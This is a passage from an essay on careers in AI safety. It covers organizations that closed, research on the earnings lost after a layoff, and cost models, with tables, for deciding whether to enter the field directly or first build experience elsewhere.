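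The Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Oxford that did some of the earliest academic work on AI risk, closed much more slowly. According to its own account, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts and closed it on April 16, 2024. Many people left during those years, but *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by Ough, reports that Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who stayed, only learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. It also reports that, among the senior staff, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up trying to build safe AI, Toby Ord moved to another Oxford institute, and Anders Sandberg joined a new research centre on the long-term future. They already had reputations in their subjects and kept working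 on them, so their moves don't show how a junior researcher or an administrator would have fared applying to a mainstream employer.

The institute's culture may have made leaving harder for junior researchers who wanted academic jobs. Over time, it put less pressure on staff to publish in the usual way, while the faculty around it valued papers in prestigious journals. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, was more conventional. It studied how to do the most good, including through work on AI, and closed in July 2025. It lists 14 placements from its programme for people preparing for economics doctorates, at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The programme was meant to lead to such placements and probably chose applicants who were likely to succeed. Still, the placements show that time at an institute few recruiters have heard of can lead to a place at a top university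 if the work follows that university's standards.

Small organizations have kept closing for lack of money. Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine-learning researchers to work on AI safety, shut down in 2025 after holding one-to-one calls with 311 of them over about 18 months. It had applied to every major funder of such work and received little or no feedback, so its former staff can't easily tell a new employer why it failed. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, ran out of funding the same year. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, so they at least had contacts outside the field.

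Larger employers can end this kind of work abruptly too. In February 2025, Fortune reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. But a big company can move people to other teams, while a nine-person nonprofit that loses its funding has no other team. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly shut the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team but doesn't dispute that it gave responsibility for areas such as biological risks to senior staff in existing teams.

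### When many people look for work at once

Suppose 20 people normally compete for 10 vacancies in AI safety. If a funder's collapse puts another 40 people out of work and cuts the vacancies to 6, the average chance of getting one falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10. People who hoped to stay in the field may spend months finding this out and start applying elsewhere only when their savings are nearly gone. Contacts who would normally tell them about jobs may be applying for those jobs themselves.

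Something like this happened to grants after FTX failed. Monthly applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 to 69 and then to 90 in 2023, though part of the increase probably came from interest in AI after ChatGPT's release, and the fund had less money to give. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) estimates that 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would have failed the stricter standard it adopted at the end of that year. About 45% of its funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, which paused most new longtermist funding commitments after the collapse. Applying to both funders would therefore have given a grantee less protection than it seemed. The pause had ended by January 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*.

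The AI safety field is too small for people leaving it to crowd the wider market for engineers. In 2025 American employers advertised about 300 AI development jobs for every person working in AI safety. Policy researchers have fewer outside options and might notice 30 former colleagues applying to the same think tanks and government offices. A bigger risk for engineers is a technology slump that coincides with a loss of safety funding. This nearly happened in 2022, when Meta announced 11,000 layoffs two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

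### How long the losses last

Research on mass layoffs suggests that a five-year recovery may be optimistic for people who lose their jobs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a layoff. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) explains that high unemployment means more competition for each job and longer periods out of work.

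At a salary of $125,000, a loss of 1.4 years' earnings would be $175,000, 50% more than in the invented example. That estimate is probably too high for most people leaving AI safety. Davis and von Wachter studied men who had been in their jobs for at least three years, at firms with 50 or more employees. Some of these men had been earning more than other employers would pay for the same work, and they lost that extra pay permanently. Staff at small nonprofits are less likely to earn such a premium, and younger people have had less time to build skills that only one employer wants.

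People who leave AI safety for a junior job may have more in common with graduates who start work during a recession, since both start in a lower position than they could have expected. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian college graduates who entered the labour market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. Graduates caught up largely by moving to better-paying employers, and those with the strongest academic backgrounds moved soonest. *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) found a slower recovery among American men, who still earned less 15 years after graduating in a bad year.

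The comparison with recession graduates could understate or overstate the gap, because those graduates have no unusual work history to explain, but people leaving AI safety have usually produced more work than a new graduate. It seems reasonable to assume that the gap closes within five years for an engineer who leaves by choice, though ten years is a safer assumption for a theorist who loses a job in a bad market. The Canadian results also suggest that the first mainstream job need not be a good one if the person is willing to move again after a year or two.

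### The job market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well within the range in which Davis and von Wachter found smaller losses. But hiring had stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Low unemployment with little hiring is good for people who already have jobs but much less helpful to someone whose grant has just ended, which strengthens the case for starting a job search before leaving.

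AI accounts for some of the weakness, though it is hard to tell how much. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count doesn't include hires that employers never made because AI could do the work, which could matter more to someone applying from outside.

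Software work has changed faster than most occupations. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An applicant who mainly offers to write code therefore has less to offer employers than in 2022. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If releases lag because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works, evaluations engineers, who test unreliable AI systems for a living, have relevant experience. Administrators and policy researchers benefit less from the demand for AI skills unless they have used these systems seriously.

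These changes also affect the people the leaver competes with. Junior developers at large companies used to learn by fixing small bugs and writing simple features under supervision. If AI agents now do much of that work, two years in such a job may teach less than it used to. Arellano-Bover found that large Spanish employers gave young workers more valuable experience, but that finding predates this change. Nobody has yet been able to follow people hired since 2025 long enough to see whether it still holds.

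A job at a well-known company may keep its value as a credential better than its value as training. If the company still selects its staff carefully, recruiters can treat a job there as a sign of ability, even if new hires learn less. Large companies may also teach things that AI has not replaced, such as how to get a change approved by several departments or keep a service running for millions of customers. Conventional experience has therefore probably lost some of its advantage in programming, but less in management and other work that depends on a large organization.

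If conventional experience became less valuable, the exit cost would fall, but no one who leaves AI safety would be better off. Suppose the researcher in the first example would have reached only $110,000 at an ordinary company, because promotions there had slowed. They still search for four months and start at $100,000, but the search now costs $36,700 and the pay gap $15,000. The exit cost is therefore about $52,000 instead of $117,000.

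## Should the cost of leaving decide whether to enter directly or prepare first?

Spending the first few years of a career at an established company, university or government body before moving into AI safety can make it easier to leave the field later. Career advisers have disagreed for years about whether people should do this. They have mostly asked which route lets someone do more good, and have paid much less attention to what happens if the person later leaves.

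### What career advisers recommend

*Working at effective altruist organisations*, an early 80,000 Hours post, acknowledged that few people had heard of these organizations and that staff had fewer experienced people to learn from. Two years at one also didn't lead to an obvious next job, as two years of accounting does. But the writer thought that strong achievements and connections often made up for this. For example, GiveWell, which recommends charities, had partnered with an $8 billion foundation, and people at other organizations had got into Y Combinator, a well-known start-up accelerator. The post warned readers that its writer was biased, as someone who worked at an effective altruist organization and wanted them to apply for jobs there.

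A list of successes leaves out the organizations that failed, and a junior employee could claim only part of the credit for any success. The writer also described the choice as partly a bet on the movement's continued success, and the collapse of FTX later showed how suddenly that bet could fail. In a 2017 profile with the same title, 80,000 Hours added that saving money was harder at these organizations and that most managers were only about 30. It still thought that staff could use their connections to move into many sectors. Its example was someone who moved from Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable giving, to a global development think tank. This doesn't show that an employer in an unrelated field, such as a bank, would have hired them.

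Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued instead in *The career and the community* (2019) that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, usually outside the movement, where they would find almost all the best mentors. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become worth the money and supervision they require. He also thought that outside experience could plausibly make someone more than ten times as valuable in a later job as they were at graduation, though he was very unsure.

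The tenfold figure makes preparing first look better than it is, because people who enter directly also improve with experience. The benefit of preparing first is only how much more they would have learned elsewhere. Ngo assumed that the most important skills, such as leading a team, carry over well between employers. He made an exception for people who were clearly an excellent fit and could learn very fast, and thought they should probably enter directly.

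80,000 Hours once promoted consulting and other prestigious corporate jobs as a way to build flexible career capital, but later decided it had probably overdone this. *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups* explains why. 80,000 Hours had become more confident about which problems mattered most, so keeping every option open seemed less valuable. It had also noticed that some more relevant routes, such as graduate study in machine learning, left people with good alternatives. And people it had advised who came back from corporate jobs were neither clearly ahead of nor clearly behind those who had focused on social impact throughout.

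80,000 Hours compared strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit and found that consulting was clearly better only for savings. But it was asking which job would impress people who work on its priority problems. It accepted that consulting firms have globally recognized names, which matter most to someone applying for a job outside those problems. The comparison therefore supports direct entry for people who stay in AI safety but provides little evidence about those who leave.

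Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, now says the choice between entering directly and preparing first depends partly on how fast AI advances. In a May 2026 interview on the organization's podcast (Qureshi, 2026), he described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years and have AI that can do almost any computer-based job by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automation of research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

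In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Todd thinks most young people should plan for something like the second scenario. A student who has just started college may not graduate before the first one plays out, and someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He thinks established people can focus on the fastest scenario because they have less to gain from further preparation.

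Todd suggests trying to enter first by taking a short course, talking to people in the field, and applying for many jobs and fellowships. Those who get no offers can then spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a start-up, in government or in another cause. So if a new graduate had an offer from a good AI safety nonprofit, Todd would usually tell them to accept it, while Ngo would usually tell them to work elsewhere first.

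Todd doesn't think direct entry always works out. His 80,000 Hours chapter *Career capital*, published the same month, describes Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight after university and soon found that she couldn't advance much further. She then spent several years in the corporate sector and thinks she should have started there. Todd also considers someone choosing between two years at a nonprofit and two years at the consultancy Deloitte followed by a nonprofit. He would recommend Deloitte only if it led to a significantly more senior nonprofit job.

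### Putting a price on the choice

None of this advice puts a figure on the exit cost. A rough comparison shows how much it should matter. Direct entry is better if:

value of the earlier years > (chance of leaving × exit cost) for direct entry − (chance of leaving × exit cost) for preparing first

The value of the earlier years is what the extra time in AI safety is worth to the person, minus any pay they give up. That worth includes the good they expect to do, so they have to decide how much of their own money they would pay to do it.

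Suppose a person has a 40% chance of eventually leaving AI safety, whether they enter directly or prepare first. Leaving costs a direct entrant $117,000, as in the earlier example of a researcher who left after four years. It costs someone who first established a record $30,000. The expected costs are $46,800 and $12,000, so entering directly makes sense only if the extra early years in AI safety are worth at least $35,000 or so. All these figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

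| What changes | Chance of leaving | Exit cost after direct entry | Earlier years must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% on both routes | $117,000 | $35,000 |
| Leaving is unlikely | 10% on both routes | $117,000 | $9,000 |
| Leaving is likely | 70% on both routes | $117,000 | $61,000 |
| People who prepare first choose better | 40% direct, 20% prepared | $117,000 | $41,000 |
| The direct entrant has little saved | 40% on both routes | $201,000 | $68,000 |
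| AI upends the job market two years after they leave | 40% on both routes | $87,000 | $23,000 |
| An engineer leaves after two years | 40% on both routes | $26,000 | Nothing |
| A theorist leaves after six years | 40% on both routes | $213,000 | $73,000 |

The exit cost after preparing first is $30,000 in every row. The engineer and the theorist come from the earlier examples of people moving into software. The engineer's exit cost is already below $30,000, so it is no reason to prepare first. The theorist needs a much better reason to enter directly, or a plan to leave sooner if things go badly.

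Savings change the result because they affect which job offers someone can refuse. If the researcher in the original example can afford to search for two months instead of four, they may have to take a job at $85,000 instead of $100,000. The search then costs less, but the pay gap starts at $40,000 instead of $25,000 and takes eight years to close, which raises the total to about $201,000.

The expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. In this example it is $46,800, but a direct entrant loses either $117,000 or nothing. Someone with a year's savings and no dependants might reasonably take that risk. A parent with rent to pay and $5,000 in the bank might not, even if they value the work equally, so the exit cost could well decide whether that parent enters directly or prepares first.

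For many others, pay will matter more than the cost of leaving. Someone who accepts $25,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere gives up $50,000 over two years, whether or not they ever leave. That is more than the $35,000 difference in expected exit costs. But an engineer with an offer from one of the better-paid nonprofits may give up nothing.

The comparison also converts very different things into dollars. Adekoya, Tan and B. point out that career capital has no common unit, because a degree or contact opens some jobs and not others. A person who would hate corporate work can't fully account for that by adding $10,000 to one side. The calculation still helps identify which assumption a decision depends on, and here the type of work and the person's savings matter more than small changes in the chance of leaving.

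### How AI timelines affect the answer

A short timeline weakens the case against direct entry, because if AI transforms the job market soon after someone leaves, an unusual work history may stop affecting their pay sooner. In the table, shortening the pay gap from five years to two cuts the threshold from $35,000 to $23,000. This assumes that the cost of leaving after preparing first stays the same and that the person can find work at all. Someone who doubts they could find work should probably put more weight on savings.

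The other effect is probably larger. Preparation delays a person's work in AI safety, so they need enough time afterwards to make up for it. In Todd's example, someone has only five years to make a difference. If they spend one year preparing and are 30% more productive for the next four, they do the equivalent of 5.2 years' work instead of 5.

More generally, if someone has *T* years in which their work matters and spends *d* of them preparing, they come out ahead when:

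(*T* − *d*) × (1 + *g*) > *T*

Here *g* is how much more productive people who prepare first are than if they had entered directly. This table shows the *g* they need after two years of preparation. The last column assumes that one in five people who prepare never make the move.

| Years in which the work matters | Gain needed if everyone moves | Gain needed if one in five never moves |
|---|---|---|
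| 3 | 200% | 275% |
| 5 | 67% | 108% |
| 10 | 25% | 56% |
| 30 | 7% | 34% |

Two years at a well-run software company might make a new graduate 25% more productive than two years at a small nonprofit would, but they are very unlikely to triple the graduate's output. Preparing first therefore makes good sense for someone who expects to have 30 years to work on AI safety, but very little for someone who expects to have three, because only one would be left after preparing. With five or ten years, the choice depends on what they would learn at the company.

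The table counts every year equally, but Todd doubts this is right for AI. He thinks the most consequential moments will come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties. If so, being well placed then could be worth more than several earlier years of junior work. This supports preparing in government, where senior people can do things that outsiders can't, more than it supports preparing in an unrelated industry.

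Some people who prepare first will never move into AI safety. In a 2021 article also called *Career capital*, 80,000 Hours cites informal polls suggesting that people may be quite likely to give up on social impact while they prepare. The polls don't distinguish people who drifted into a comfortable job from those who learned more and sensibly changed their minds. Both groups count as losses to AI safety, but the second may be better off. Some people who enter directly also leave, so if those who prepare first would have quit at the same rate after entering directly, the last column exaggerates the disadvantage of preparing.

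### What it costs to enter later

People who prepare first also have a conversion cost, the time and pay they lose when they move into AI safety. If they spend four months studying and applying without pay, that costs $41,700 at a salary of $125,000. This is more than the $35,000 by which preparing first reduced their expected exit cost, so direct entry would be cheaper even if the earlier years in AI safety were worth nothing. If only half of them need those four months, the expected conversion cost is about $20,800, and the earlier years have to be worth only $14,000 for direct entry to break even.

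Interviews conducted in 2026 suggest that the move into AI safety can take much longer than four months. The interviewers spoke to seven people who ran organizations or matched candidates with jobs, and to 18 professionals trying to join the field, who averaged about 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. Thirteen of the professionals called it the most complicated career move they had attempted. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable.

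Much of the difficulty was that AI safety organizations struggled to judge outside experience, just as outside employers can struggle to judge experience in AI safety. Three organizations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what evidence the organizations wanted. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that partly tested whether applicants had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. By one account, a reviewer might spend only 30 seconds on a résumé, about as little time as a recruiter at a technology firm has to understand an unfamiliar career.

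The organizations may have had good reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The interviews also probably overstate how hard the move usually is. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems in the field, and people who had moved easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying.

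People with government experience get conflicting signals about its value in AI safety. Several people told a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, that former officials were too rigid for the field. Yet employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 said direct government experience was one of the main things candidates for governance jobs lacked. Few of those interviews concerned governance, but the finding makes sense because people can't learn how a ministry works from papers alone.

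Other evidence supports preparing first for some jobs. *AI safety is maturing* reports that several people interviewed about operations and management roles thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, but that the judgement those roles require takes years to develop. MATS found that putting safety research into a frontier company's products requires senior engineering skills, which people usually gain through years in industry. Experienced engineers also got more out of AI coding tools, because they noticed when the code was badly designed.

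MATS found that the strongest hiring signal was the employer having worked directly with the candidate, or having heard a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. A person can easily spend five years becoming a better engineer without meeting anyone whose opinion an AI safety organization trusts. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* says that small organizations can't match big technology companies' pay, so they look for signs of motivation, ideally including past career choices. BlueDot has an interest in this advice because it recommends its own free course as one such sign. If BlueDot is right, a long stay at a bank could make employers doubt a candidate's motivation, and the candidate would have to address that.

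A relevant degree didn't solve the problem for one software developer in Canada either. They had studied philosophy at Oxford and worked in software for about five years, then took a master's degree in international affairs to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. While studying, they wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, did a government internship and sent summaries of safety research to a senior official. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy and for vacancies at organizations connected with a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews.

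The developer thought that Canada had few such jobs and that they had too little hard policy experience. One application asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on, and they had no good answer. Researchers and officials had told the developer that they sounded highly qualified, but people who aren't hiring can say this without having to act on it. The degree gave the developer knowledge and a credential but didn't show that they could do the job. A few years in an ordinary government post might have worked better, if they could have got one.

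It worked for Jess Whittlestone, whom Todd uses as an example. She also studied philosophy at Oxford, then worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. But she entered when AI policy was a much smaller field, and career guides naturally feature examples that ended well.

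### Does the advice encourage too many people to try?

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has used a toy model to argue that advice to switch into AI safety is miscalibrated. It concerns Alice, a senior software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in the field. She should try if the chance that each application succeeds is greater than:

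break-even chance = yearly cost of trying / (applications per year × lifetime benefit of success)

Suppose, as an invented example, that trying costs Alice $60,000 a year in lost income and donations. She makes 24 applications a year, and getting a job would be worth $120,000 to her, including the good she would do. Her break-even chance per application is 60,000 / (24 × 120,000), or about 2.1%. At that rate, 12 applications over six months would give her about a 22% chance of at least one offer. Trying would be just worth it, even though she would get no offer in those six months nearly four times out of five. An adviser could therefore give good advice to each person and still see most of them fail.

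The model also estimates how many applicants would be best for the field. Each new applicant slightly improves the best hires, but most fail, and their donations stop while they try. In the contributor's main example, the field benefits from another applicant only if they add at least $18,000 of impact a year. One more application costs Alice only about $690, so she has reason to keep applying long after the benefit to the field has fallen below the $18,000 threshold. In one version, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but people would keep joining until there were more than 178,000.

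That version assumes that a few applicants are vastly better than everyone else, so a huge pool can be worthwhile because it helps organizations find them. If the best applicants are only somewhat better than average, each successful applicant mostly replaces someone nearly as good, and the gain may not outweigh a large pay cut. Nobody has measured which is true of AI safety. The contributor claims only that advisers lack the data to know whether current advice does harm overall, and that they don't suffer the consequences when people fail.

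The last claim is the most convincing part of the argument. The precise numbers depend on assumptions that often don't hold:

- **Applications succeed or fail independently.** The contributor admits that this is too optimistic. If one person in ten has a 21% chance with each application and everyone else has none, the average is still 2.1%, but the chance of any offer from 12 applications falls from 22% to 9%. Alice could limit her losses by stopping after several early rejections.
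- **She stops work to apply.** If she applies in the evenings, the attempt costs her time but little income, and most of the supposed waste disappears. The contributor suggests applying for a few jobs before resigning.
- **Employers can tell who is best.** The 2026 interviews suggest that they often can't, at least with people from other fields. A bigger pool would then improve hiring by less than the model predicts, which makes the problem worse.
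- **The number of jobs is fixed.** AI safety organizations say they lack senior people to supervise others, so an experienced hire could make room for several junior ones. The contributor also excludes people who found organizations.
- **Success is permanent.** The model discounts future benefits but doesn't include the chance that Alice later leaves, or what leaving would cost her.

The contributor thinks the problem is probably less severe for people early in their careers, who have less to lose from switching. This is one reason not to prepare first. A new graduate who spends six months trying to enter AI safety might give up $40,000 in pay. Ten years later, they could lose $100,000 and seniority at a good employer by making the same attempt. They would have more savings to live on, but perhaps also a mortgage and children.

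### Ways to combine the two

Many people can combine the two routes. Adekoya and colleagues suggest several low-commitment ways to do this, such as choosing a relevant thesis topic or doing a side project while working elsewhere. A student can also do a fellowship during a degree. They keep their place at university, earn a reference from someone in AI safety, and still graduate with a credential that recruiters recognize. If the work doesn't suit them, they lose almost nothing by leaving.

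A single fellowship may not be enough to get a job. Some organizations told MATS that three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. A student could continue part-time with the same mentor during the next academic year, so the mentor can see how they work with less help. This seems a better use of time than a second fellowship with someone new, unless the first mentor was bad at mentoring or the student wants to change subjects.

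Having to resign is the obvious obstacle for people who already have a job. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to expect an established professional to quit and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme that guarantees nothing afterwards. One reader replied that such barriers help select committed people, but conceded that they also exclude some who have families to support. The barriers also favour people with savings, which have little to do with how well someone would do the job.

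Taking leave from a job removes much of this risk. An engineer who earns $125,000 would lose about $11,000 in pay by spending 12 weeks at MATS on its current stipend, and the free housing and meals would make up some of that. If they can return to the same job, they avoid an unpaid search and don't have to convince a new recruiter. The Norwegian research on former entrepreneurs also found that people who went back to their original employer lost less income. The engineer should get the right to return in writing and check whether the employer would own any research they do while away. Many employers will refuse leave, especially to someone they hired recently.

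An ordinary engineering job at a frontier AI company pays well and puts a name on the engineer's résumé that most technology recruiters recognize. It can also lead to safety work, since these companies rely heavily on existing staff to build safety measures into their products, according to MATS. But a transfer isn't guaranteed, and the engineer may spend years making models more capable in the meantime, which isn't neutral preparation for someone who thinks that work increases the danger from AI.

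Some people have joined a frontier company's safety team almost directly. Daniel Ziegler could already program when he left college, and he emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to enter the field. He studied intensively with a housemate for six weeks, reading 20 to 30 papers and reproducing the main algorithms, and then joined OpenAI's safety team as a research engineer. Someone taking the same approach now would face far more competition. His case also shows that people who enter directly can join a well-known employer, and someone with his record would have had much less trouble leaving than a researcher from a six-person nonprofit.

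People can set a date to reconsider whichever route they take, which matters most if their exit cost rises quickly. The theorist in the table needs the earlier years to be worth $73,000 if they would leave after six years. Deciding after two years instead lowers their exit cost to $82,000 and the threshold to about $21,000. An engineer gains less from deciding early because their exit cost rises more slowly.

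The review should include some evidence from outside the field. After 18 months, a direct entrant could apply for five or ten mainstream jobs while still employed and see whether anyone offers an interview. A few rejections wouldn't prove much, but getting no interviews at all would be a reason to publish code, find an outside collaborator or start a serious job search. The entrant should also check how long their savings would last and when the organization's current grant ends.

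Someone who prepares first needs a deadline, because a promotion or pay rise can always make next year look like a better time to move. They could plan to start applying for AI safety jobs after two years and to stop after, say, 20 serious applications or six months. If nobody offers them a job, they are still employed and can ask what was missing before they try again. Being refused a transition grant is also useful information, though one funder may be wrong.
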